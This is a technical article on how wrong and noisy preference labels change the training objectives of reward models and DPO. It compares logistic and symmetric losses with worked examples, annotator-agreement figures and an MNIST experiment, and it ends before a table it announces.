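# How label noise changes the objectives of preference-based reward learning

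## Preference labels, training losses and wrong labels

Preference-based reward learning trains AI systems from comparisons between responses. Nobody has a formula for a good response to an open-ended question, but most people can read two responses and say which they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices and train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people picked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

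Some of the recorded choices are wrong, for example because an annotator misread the question or clicked the wrong button, or because a script wrote the winner into the wrong column. The effect on the trained model depends on the pattern of the errors and on the loss function, the formula that scores the model's predictions during training. In some combinations, the errors only weaken the training signal, and enough data still produces the model that perfect labels would have produced, but in others the errors change which model scores best under the loss.

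### From a comparison to a loss

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw a prompt, sample two responses from a supervised fine-tuned language model, and ask a labeller which is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw a query with two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". After filtering for quality, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people, of which 148 were ties.

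The basic losses cannot represent ties or the difference between "much better" and "slightly better", so each judgement is reduced to a single label, y = +1 if the annotator prefers the first response and y = −1 if they prefer the second. Some developers keep the grades by converting them to soft labels, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that these numbers are chosen by intuition and are not based on any account of how people assign grades.

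The standard account of the binary label is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response a has an underlying reward r*(a), and that the probability of preferring the first response is a logistic function of the reward difference:

p = P(y = +1) = σ(r*(a₁) − r*(a₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a reward difference of 0.85 gives about 0.70, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference affects p, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves p unchanged.

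The model in training has its own reward function r, and its margin on a pair is z = r(a₁) − r(a₂). The product yz is positive when the model ranks the pair as the label does. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use this to treat reward learning as ordinary binary classification, with the risk

R = E[ℓ(yz)],

the average of some loss ℓ over pairs and labels. The logistic loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), turns this into maximum-likelihood fitting of the Bradley–Terry model.

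Suppose the model gives the two responses in a pair rewards of 1.8 and 0.8, so the margin is z = 1. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.313 if the label is +1 and log(1 + e) = 1.313 if it is −1. If annotators choose the first response 70% of the time, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.313 + 0.3 × 1.313 = 0.613. The minimum expected loss is 0.611, at z = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, where σ(z) = 0.70. The logistic loss therefore pushes the margin towards the value at which the model's predicted probability, σ(z), equals the frequency of the labels. Labelling errors that change this frequency also change the target margin.

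DPO uses the same loss with a different margin. RLHF looks for a policy π (a language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that earns high reward without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, and a parameter β sets the price of straying. The exact solution makes π(a) proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

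The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The remaining term, β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), is DPO's implicit reward, and the margin z is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. For example, if β = 0.5 and the policy doubles the first response's probability relative to the reference policy and halves the second's, then z = 0.5 × log 4 = 0.693, and the predicted probability that the first response is preferred is 2/3. Any statement about a loss as a function of z therefore applies to both reward models and DPO policies.

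### A wavering preference and a wrong record

Labels can vary because an annotator makes errors or because the annotator's preference is weak. If an annotator asked about the same pair on many days would choose the first response 70% of the time, then p = 0.7. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this variation, and the other 30% of choices are not errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize much of current practice in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but they agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference and that training on it is defensible.

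The other source of variation comes after the annotator has decided. The clean label y is the choice that the annotator's judgement gives on that occasion, the noisy label ỹ is the one in the dataset, and the flip rate ε is the probability that ỹ is the reverse of y. A bug in a script is the clearest example. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of all examples. Researchers who simulate annotators also distinguish the two sources. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which follows an earlier benchmark called B-Pref, applies "stochasticity" and "mistakes" to its artificial labels as separate perturbations.

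The two combine by simple bookkeeping. The recorded label is +1 either because the clean label was +1 and survived, or because it was −1 and flipped:

p̃ = P(ỹ = +1) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, this gives p̃ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. Rearranging gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flips move every preference closer to ½ by the same factor, and they never change which response has the majority as long as ε is below one half. The flip rate can't be determined from the recorded frequency alone, because 0.62 fits a 70% preference with 20% flips, a 62% preference with no flips, or a unanimous preference with 38% flips.

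Flips from two independent sources do not simply add, because a label that flips twice is right again. The final label is wrong only if exactly one of the two flips happens:

ε = ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁) = ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₁ε₂.

Researchers who study label noise usually inject flips into data that already contain some wrong labels, so the total noise rate differs from the injected rate. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on the human labels of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and found that the model's predictions contradicted 25% of them. If those were all independent errors, an experiment that adds "20% noise" to HH-RLHF would have a total noise rate of 0.25 + 0.20 − 2(0.25 × 0.20) = 0.35.

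The contradicted labels were not necessarily errors. Xu and colleagues reversed them and trained DPO policies on both the original and the modified data. Reversing the labels raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%, which suggests that it corrected more labels than it made wrong. On TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons where the model contradicted 20% of the labels, the gain was less than one percentage point. The 25% is best treated as a rough indication of the existing noise.

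### Four patterns of error

The formula for p̃ holds for any single pair. Kinds of noise differ in how ε varies from pair to pair.

- Uniform noise: every label has the same chance of reversal, whatever the prompt, the responses or the clean label. An annotator's finger slips on one click in fifty, on easy and hard questions alike.
- Asymmetric noise: the flip rate depends on whether the first or the second response is truly better. A tired annotator sometimes clicks the left-hand answer without reading the other, which spoils only the labels of pairs where the right-hand answer is better.
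- Prompt-dependent noise: the flip rate varies with the prompt alone. An annotator with no medical training makes more mistakes on questions about drug doses than on verses for a birthday card.
- Pair-dependent noise: the flip rate varies with the prompt and both responses. An annotator misses an arithmetic slip in a confident, well-laid-out answer, but would have judged a different pair of answers to the same question correctly.

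Most experiments use uniform noise because it is easy to generate. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the chosen and rejected responses of each training pair independently, with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.30. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that noise in real preference data is seldom uniform, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

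The type of noise can depend on the order in which responses are listed. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate asymmetric noise with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. This example fits the definition if GPT-4's response is always listed first. If the order is shuffled, the error depends on the content of the responses, and the noise is pair-dependent.

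### The affine relation

Let R be the clean risk, the expected loss under clean labels, and R̃ the noisy risk, the expected loss under recorded ones. Training can only see the second. The relation between them is affine if

R̃ = aR + b,

where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on the model in training.

For two candidate reward functions r and r′, this gives R̃(r) − R̃(r′) = a(R(r) − R(r′)). The constant b cancels and a is positive, so whichever candidate is better on clean labels is also better on noisy ones. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, clean risks of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50 become noisy risks of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.50. The gaps between candidates shrink, but their order stays the same. The gradient of R̃ is also a times the gradient of R, so the expected update points in the same direction but is shorter, which a larger step size can offset.

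This holds in expectation. In a finite dataset, wrong labels shrink the gaps between models but not the random scatter of the labels, so it takes more comparisons to tell two similar models apart.

The relation between the noisy risk and the clean risk R also depends on the loss. Under uniform noise, the noisy risk is (1 − ε) times R plus ε times the risk the same model would have if every label were reversed. This reversed-label risk varies between models, but it equals a constant minus R when the loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z. The logistic loss is not symmetric.

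### How much annotators disagree

Published agreement figures vary a good deal with the task and with the people.

*TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% between human annotators on 300 sampled pairs. Wu's 50 participants, recruited online, matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. The HH-RLHF paper had reported 63% agreement between its researchers and its annotators. *Omni-Reward* (2025) still dropped 15% of its samples because its annotators reached no consensus, even though they were a small group of PhD students with explicit written criteria for each comparison.

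People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". Some of the other 24 judgments may have changed to a tie, so the reversal rate may be below 32%. Ties can account for much of the disagreement between people too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two humans who compared research ideas gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases and opposite verdicts in only 10.0%.

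Automatic estimates of label error vary even more. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a trained classifier gives low probability, on five datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. The two highest figures may overstate how many comparisons are wrong, because Pan and colleagues work with single responses. Their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Xu and colleagues give. A decent response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled on its own, even though the comparison was right.

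### Why disagreement is not a flip rate

Suppose two annotators have the same probability p of preferring the first response, and their recorded labels flip independently. If p̃ is the probability that a recorded label favors the first response, the two labels agree with probability p̃² + (1 − p̃)². When p = 0.7 and no labels flip, the dataset has no errors and agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. When everyone prefers the first response but 30% of labels flip, p̃ is also 0.7 and agreement is also 58%. The agreement rate alone therefore can't distinguish label errors from real differences in preference.

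Agreement between two labels puts an upper limit on the flip rate if both labels flip independently at the same uniform rate ε. Agreement then cannot exceed ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)², the value it reaches when every preference is unanimous. An agreement of 63% is therefore compatible with any flip rate from zero to about 24%, and 80% with any rate from zero to about 11%. If annotators share mistakes, agreement no longer limits the flip rate. Language models used as annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which would also happen if they all chose the same confident wrong answer.

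Collecting more votes per pair does not separate p from ε, because the split of the votes estimates only p̃, which depends on both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from such splits, using datasets with several annotations per comparison. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which deals with image generators, notes that annotations can differ because of plain mistakes or each annotator's subjective understanding, and that "correct" is sometimes hard to define.

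Ghafouri and colleagues tried to classify the causes of 44 inconsistencies in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings. In each case, the same person had scored identical content at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to measurement faults such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. By this classification, which relied on judgement and covered a small sample, only the 4 measurement faults resemble flips. A person with no opinion is closer to p = 0.5, where a flip changes nothing because p̃ is also 0.5.

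The reward used to check the labels can also be at fault. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that 60% and 55% of human preferences in two simulated robot-hand datasets contradict the ground-truth reward, and calls this noise. If those were uniform flip rates, reversing every label would improve the data. It seems likelier that people were judging the movements by something other than the programmed reward.

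Wu's experiment suggests that asking annotators to check their own records is an unreliable way to measure ε directly. On four trials per person, the page that asked participants to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

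## Uniform flips with symmetric losses

Under uniform noise, a comparison with clean label y and margin z contributes ℓ(yz) to the noisy risk with probability 1 − ε and ℓ(−yz) with probability ε:

R̃ = E[(1 − ε)ℓ(yz) + εℓ(−yz)].

Moving εℓ(yz) from the first term to the second leaves the total unchanged:

R̃ = E[(1 − 2ε)ℓ(yz) + ε(ℓ(yz) + ℓ(−yz))].

Reversing y only swaps the two terms of ℓ(yz) + ℓ(−yz), so this sum equals ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) whatever the label. The average of ℓ(yz) is the clean risk R, which gives

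R̃ = (1 − 2ε)R + ε·E[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

This identity holds for every loss. The first term is the clean risk times a constant, and the constant is positive as long as ε is below one half. The second term contains no labels, but it generally depends on the model through the margins. With the logistic loss, for example, it grows as the margins grow. If the loss is symmetric, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the constant K, and the relation is affine:

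R̃ = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proves this for classifiers. It calls a loss noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives a classifier with the same accuracy on clean data as training on clean labels. Its proof establishes the stronger result that the model with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) had already shown noise tolerance for the zero–one loss, which is 0 when the model ranks a pair as the label does and 1 otherwise.

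The zero–one loss is symmetric with K = 1 (if a tie counts as ½), and its risk is the share of labels that the model contradicts. Suppose model A contradicts 30% of the clean labels, model B contradicts 40%, and 20% of all labels flip. Four fifths of the labels that A contradicted do not flip, which is 24% of the total. One fifth of the labels that A matched become contradictions, which adds 14%. Model A therefore contradicts 38% of the recorded labels, and the same count for B gives 32% + 12% = 44%. The formula gives the same results: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.38 and 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.44. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, but A still has the lower risk. A perfect model would still contradict 20% of the recorded labels, so a noisy test set understates the accuracy of any model that is better than chance.

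### Even and odd parts

The identity is easier to see after splitting the loss into two pieces, an even part e(z) = ½(ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)) and an odd part o(z) = ½(ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)). The even part keeps its value when z changes sign, and the odd part reverses. Since y is +1 or −1,

ℓ(yz) = e(z) + y·o(z).

The label affects the loss only through the odd part. On a pair whose first response wins with probability p, the average of y is 2p − 1, and flips shrink this average to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). The expected losses on that pair are

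clean: e(z) + (2p − 1)·o(z),

noisy: e(z) + (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1)·o(z).

So uniform flips leave the even part unchanged and multiply the odd part by 1 − 2ε. If the even part varies with z, flips change the relative weight of the two parts, which can move the minimum.

This also shows that no other kind of loss gives an affine relation in general. Suppose the noisy expected loss on this one pair equals a times the clean one plus b, at every margin z. Then

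(1 − a)·e(z) + (1 − 2ε − a)(2p − 1)·o(z) = b for all z.

Replacing z by −z reverses the sign of the second term and changes nothing else, so the second term must be zero for every z. If p is not ½ and the loss uses the labels, meaning that o is not zero everywhere, then a = 1 − 2ε. This leaves 2ε·e(z) = b, so the even part is constant and the loss is symmetric, with ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K. An affine relation that holds for all data distributions must hold for this one, so it also requires a symmetric loss. The only exceptions are even losses such as z², which ignore the labels and so are unaffected by flips.

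Training only needs the noisy risk to rank candidate models in the same order as the clean risk. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that even this requires a symmetric loss if the candidates include randomised models, which draw their score for each input from a distribution. A randomised model's risk is the average of the risks of the scores it draws. Two risk functions that rank all such averages in the same order must be positive affine functions of each other, for the same reason that a person's choices between lotteries determine their utility function up to scale and origin.

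Reward models are not usually randomised, so a loss can fail this test and still have the right minimum. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if the model can represent any function, every loss whose minimum classifies correctly with clean labels also has a minimum that does so under uniform flips. Symmetric losses have the advantage when the model is too limited to fit the true preferences, because the affine relation holds for any set of candidates, including those available to a small network that has to get some pairs wrong.

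### Sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses

The zero–one loss is flat on both sides of zero, so gradient descent can't use it. Several other losses are also symmetric but have a usable slope.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | K | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = −5 | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 1 | −0.25 | −0.007 | no |
| Ramp | ½ − z/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | −1 | −1 | yes |

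For the sigmoid loss, ℓ(−z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) = e^z/(1 + e^z), and adding ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z) gives 1. For the ramp loss, ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) are ½ − z/2 and ½ + z/2 when z is between −1 and 1, and outside that range one is 0 and the other is 1. For the unhinged loss, the sum is (1 − z) + (1 + z) = 2. Ghosh and colleagues add the probit loss, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution.

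Some symmetric losses are useless for training. A constant loss gives the model nothing to learn from, and minimizing 1 + z trains it to rank every pair backwards. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved that a symmetric loss is classification-calibrated (minimizing it puts each input on the side of the majority label) exactly when its lowest value over positive z is below its lowest value over z ≤ 0. The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses meet this condition.

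The unhinged loss is the only convex loss in the table, and it has no lower bound. Symmetry requires that ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z). If ℓ(z) is convex, so is ℓ(−z), which makes K − ℓ(−z) concave. The loss is therefore both convex and concave, so it is a straight line, and a line that is not flat falls without limit in one direction. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and translation.

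A developer who wants a symmetric loss must therefore accept either a non-convex loss or one with no minimum. The unhinged loss needs an outside limit on the scores, because the model can always lower the risk by making its margins larger. With DPO, training would keep pushing the probability of rejected responses towards zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues limit the scores by regularisation, an added penalty on large weights. They also prove that very strong regularisation makes the usual convex losses behave like the unhinged loss, because it keeps the margins close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line.

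The sigmoid and ramp losses have minimum values, but their tails are flat. If a label is wrong and the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, ỹz is very negative and the label has almost no influence on the update. A correct label also has almost no influence when the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, so the model corrects such mistakes slowly. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that training with a symmetric loss can be computationally hard and sometimes performs badly for this reason. DPO largely avoids this problem at the start of training because the policy begins equal to the reference policy, so every margin is zero, where the sigmoid loss is steepest.

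Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose the barrier hinge loss as a compromise. It is convex and never negative, but it meets the symmetric condition only over part of the range of z.

### Wrong labels on single responses

Charoenphakdee and colleagues also extend the affine relation to data in which individual items are mislabeled. The data come in two pools, each containing some items that belong in the other. The model learns to score items from the first pool above items from the second, and its loss depends on the difference between two scores, as a reward model's loss does.

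Suppose users approve or reject single responses, and 90% of the approved pool and 30% of the rejected pool are actually good. A developer builds comparisons by drawing one response from each pool and labelling the approved one as better. The label is right in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of these comparisons and backwards in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. In the other 34%, the two responses are equally good or equally bad, so neither order is correct.

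With a symmetric loss, a backwards comparison contributes K minus the loss for the correct order. A comparison between two responses of the same kind contributes K/2 on average, because each order is equally likely. The noisy risk is therefore 0.63R + 0.03(K − R) + 0.34 × K/2 = 0.60R + 0.20K. Uniform flips give the same relation at ε = 0.2, although the two pools have different error rates. In general, if π and π′ are the shares of good responses in the two pools, R is multiplied by π − π′ and the added constant is K(1 − π + π′)/2.

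If the loss is not symmetric, the three constants become averages of ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) over the corresponding kinds of pair. Charoenphakdee and colleagues call these averages "excessive terms". These terms depend on the model, and cancelling them requires an estimate of how contaminated the pools are.

### Order without size

Symmetric losses lose the size of reward differences. On a pair where the recorded label favours the first response with probability p̃, the expected sigmoid loss is

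p̃(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − p̃)σ(z) = p̃ + (1 − 2p̃)σ(z).

This loss is linear in σ(z), the model's predicted probability, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. The loss falls as σ(z) approaches 1 if p̃ is above ½, and as σ(z) approaches 0 if p̃ is below ½. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this as Theorem 3.4. Uniform flips never move p̃ across ½, so the optimum is the same with and without noise. However, the optimum is also the same for a 51% preference and a 99% preference.

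For the pair from the previous section, p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, so p̃ = 0.62. The expected sigmoid loss on noisy labels is 0.452 at a margin of 0.847, where the model's prediction matches the clean preference. The loss falls to 0.391 at a margin of 3 and approaches 0.38 as the margin grows, so minimizing it pushes the margin past 0.847.

A similar problem arises across several responses. If the true order from worst to best is C, B, A, then rewards of (0, 10, 20) and (0, 10, 40) both come within 0.0001 of the lowest possible sigmoid risk. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove more generally that minimizing a symmetric loss does not recover the underlying probability.

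Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. Best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, makes the same choice whether the top response leads by 10 or by 40. RLHF also depends on the size of the reward differences, because it weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

### Why the order is enough to improve a policy

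Nishimori and colleagues argue that a policy trained on the right order still improves on the reference policy. Their method, symmetric preference optimization (SymPO), keeps DPO's margin but replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one. With the sigmoid loss, the objective is the average of σ(−ỹz).

Nishimori and colleagues show that minimising a classification-calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward, one that puts every pair of responses in the true order. They assume that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward and that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. They also use the same affine relation to cover asymmetric noise.

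The second step goes from the order to the policy. Let w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of response a. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. The expected true reward under π is the average of r*(a)w(a) under π_ref, so

E_π[r*] − E_πref[r*] = Cov(r*, w),

where the covariance is taken over responses drawn from the reference policy. DPO's implicit reward is β log w(a), so if the implicit reward has the right order, so does w. Now draw two responses a and a′ independently from the reference policy. The covariance is half the average of (r*(a) − r*(a′))(w(a) − w(a′)). The two brackets never have opposite signs, so the covariance can't be negative, and it is positive unless all responses have the same true reward. The same proof covers RLHF with a separate reward model, where w(a) is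 proportional to exp(r(a)/β).

Improvement is a much weaker property than optimality. A policy that shifts only a thousandth of its probability from the worst response to the best meets the improvement condition. A policy that moves much further can increase the expected reward and still do badly on the RLHF objective, which subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy.

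Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The reference policy has an expected reward of 1 and no divergence, so it scores 1.00 on the full objective. The optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 and scores 1.31. Fully minimising the sigmoid loss sends the margins to infinity and puts all the probability on the best response. The expected reward rises to 2, but the divergence is log 3 = 1.10, so the policy scores 0.90, less than the reference policy. In practice, developers stop long before that point, so the size of the margins depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the preferences.

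The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on finite data will misrank some pairs, and then the theorem no longer applies. The covariance identity still holds, so a few misranked pairs do not harm the average as long as w and the true reward have positive covariance.

### A mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses

Liang and colleagues designed ROPO's loss to keep some of the information about size. It is

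4α/(1 + α)² × (logistic loss + α × sigmoid loss),

where α is at least 1 and is 14 in their main experiments. At that value the logistic loss has a weight of 0.25 and the sigmoid loss a weight of 3.48.

This formula comes from an analysis of the gradient. In DPO, the weight of a comparison in the update is σ(−ỹz), which rises towards 1 as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. A wrong label therefore has the most influence when the model is most clearly right. The sigmoid loss multiplies this weight by σ(ỹz), and the product falls towards zero under strong disagreement. ROPO's weight peaks at 1 near a margin of zero and levels off at 0.25 as disagreement grows. When the model contradicts the label by a margin of 3, the comparison has a weight of 0.95 under DPO and 0.39 under ROPO.

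Liang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping some of the logistic loss. It produces softer preference probabilities, which they think could help avoid discrimination against minorities, and it responds more strongly to disagreement, which may be useful when the labels are clean.

The mixture is not symmetric, so flips do change its target. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

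(q − p̃)/(q(1 − q)) = α(2p̃ − 1), where q = σ(z).

With α = 14 and a clean 70% preference, the solution is q = 0.95, a margin of 3.0. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers p̃ to 0.62 and the solution to q = 0.91, a margin of 2.3. Both margins overstate the preference, but they are finite, and a stronger preference still gives a larger margin.

The sigmoid part of the loss also helps ROPO filter out wrong labels. ROPO alternates between training the model and discarding the comparisons with the largest losses, so wrong labels must have larger losses than right ones before training has finished. Liang and colleagues compare how close a partly trained model must be to its optimum to guarantee this. With the logistic loss, the optimal predictions for a right and a wrong label can be very close together. If 30% of labels flip and both pairs have a 60% majority, the optimal probability is 0.54 for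 a label that matches the majority and 0.46 for one that contradicts it, so the model's predictions must be within 0.04 of the optimum. With the sigmoid loss, the optimal predictions are 1 and 0, so being within 0.5 is enough.

This contrast overstates the difference. For any given model, the logistic and sigmoid losses both fall as ỹz rises, so they rank the comparisons in the same order, and discarding the 20% with the highest loss removes the same comparisons under either. Any benefit must come from the model that the loss produces, and there seems to be a benefit. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, about 60% of the comparisons with the top 20% of ROPO losses had wrong labels, compared with about 34% for DPO.

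### How many more labels

Ghosh and colleagues prove the affine relation for expected losses, and offer only a plausibility argument for finite samples.

With a symmetric loss, ℓ(ỹz) = K/2 + ỹ·o(z), where o is the odd part of ℓ. If two models give a pair margins z and z′, their losses differ by ỹd, where d = o(z) − o(z′). Flips shrink the average difference from E[yd] to (1 − 2ε)E[yd], but they leave the average squared difference unchanged because (ỹd)² = d² for either label. The average difference is therefore smaller relative to the variation across labels, which stays about the same or grows slightly.

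Averaging over n labels reduces the scatter by a factor of √n. To make up for a signal that is 1 − 2ε times as large, the dataset needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels:

| Flip rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to clean data | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.25 | 25 | 100 |

These figures are close when the two models are hard to tell apart, and too low when the clean labels are nearly unanimous. For example, for a single pair with a 70% preference, it takes 21 clean labels to put the observed majority two standard errors above one half. With 30% flips, the recorded preference falls to 58%, and it takes about 152 labels, or 7.25 times as many.

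Under this formula, lowering the flip rate from 30% to 15% reduces the multiplier from 6.25 to 2.04, so each label at the lower rate is worth about three at the higher rate.

Training also stops short of the exact minimum. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that, for the sigmoid loss, a model's excess error rate (above the lowest that any model could reach) is at most twice its excess clean risk. Under uniform flips, the excess clean risk is the excess noisy risk times 1/(1 − 2ε). If ε = 0.3 and the noisy sigmoid risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the clean risk is within 0.025 of its own minimum, and the model's error rate on clean labels is at most 5 percentage points above the lowest possible.

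### An experiment with handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues tested several losses on pairs of images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The true reward of an image is its digit, and the label for each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model, so a 2 is preferred to a 1 with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The training set had 10,000 pairs, none with two equal digits. They flipped each label with a fixed probability, trained a small convolutional network for 100 passes over the data, and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward on 1,000 test pairs. The figures are average accuracies (%) over five random seeds.

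| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

At 40% flips, the ramp and sigmoid losses are more than ten points ahead of the logistic loss. The standard deviations across seeds are at most 1.6 points for these three losses, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The ramp and sigmoid losses are also slightly ahead without flips. One possible reason is that, under the Bradley–Terry model, about 9% of the "clean" labels favour the smaller digit. A loss that gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the learned reward may be less affected by these.

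Symmetric losses also need many more labels as the noise increases, although their minimum does not move. At a 40% flip rate, 10,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 400 clean ones.

With unlimited data, a network that could represent any reward function would also learn the right order from the logistic loss, so the experiment does not show that this loss has the wrong minimum. A more likely cause of the result is that 100 passes over 10,000 pairs gave the network time to memorise wrong labels, and the logistic loss gives most weight to the labels that the network has not yet fitted.

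The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it reaches only 77.7% accuracy even without flips. Its expected value is 1 − E[y(r(a₁) − r(a₂))], which is linear in the reward of each image. The network clips rewards to between −20 and 20, so the risk is lowest when every digit that wins more often than it loses (5 to 9) gets 20 and every other digit (0 to 4) gets −20. Of the 45 possible pairs of different digits, the model correctly ranks the 25 with one digit from each group. The digits in the other 20 pairs have equal rewards, and the model gets half of these pairs right on average, so its expected accuracy is (25 + 10)/45 = 77.8%.

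That is almost exactly the measured figure, which suggests that the network found the minimum. The unhinged loss does not preserve the order of responses when rewards are bounded, although Nishimori and colleagues list it among the losses that do. As the affine relation predicts, flips don't change the reward function that minimizes this loss, but that function gives a 5 and a 9 the same reward even with perfect labels.

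## Uniform flips with the logistic and squared losses

Reward models and DPO normally use the logistic loss, ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), which is not symmetric. Since log(1 + e^u) = u + log(1 + e^(−u)), it satisfies

ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u.

Reversing a clean label y therefore adds yz to the loss on that comparison. Under uniform noise this happens with probability ε, so

R̃ = R + ε·E[yz].

When the model ranks a pair the same way as the clean label, yz grows with the margin, so flips penalize large correct margins. The size of the penalty depends on the model, so R̃ is not an affine function of R.

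The penalty can change which of two models has the lower risk. Suppose annotators prefer the first response of a pair 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip. Model A has a margin z of 2.20 and correctly predicts a preference probability of 0.90. Model B has a margin of 1.05 and predicts 0.74. A has the lower risk on clean labels, 0.325 against 0.406. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 × z, which adds 0.352 to A's risk and 0.167 to B's. B therefore has the lower risk on noisy labels, 0.573 against 0.677.

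### The target margin under noise

B's margin in this example is the best possible one for the noisy labels. On a single pair, the derivative of the expected noisy loss with respect to z is σ(z) − p̃, so the minimum is at

z̃ = logit(p̃) = log(p̃/(1 − p̃)).

This assumes that the model can choose this pair's margin without affecting any other pair's. The table gives the target for several flip rates.

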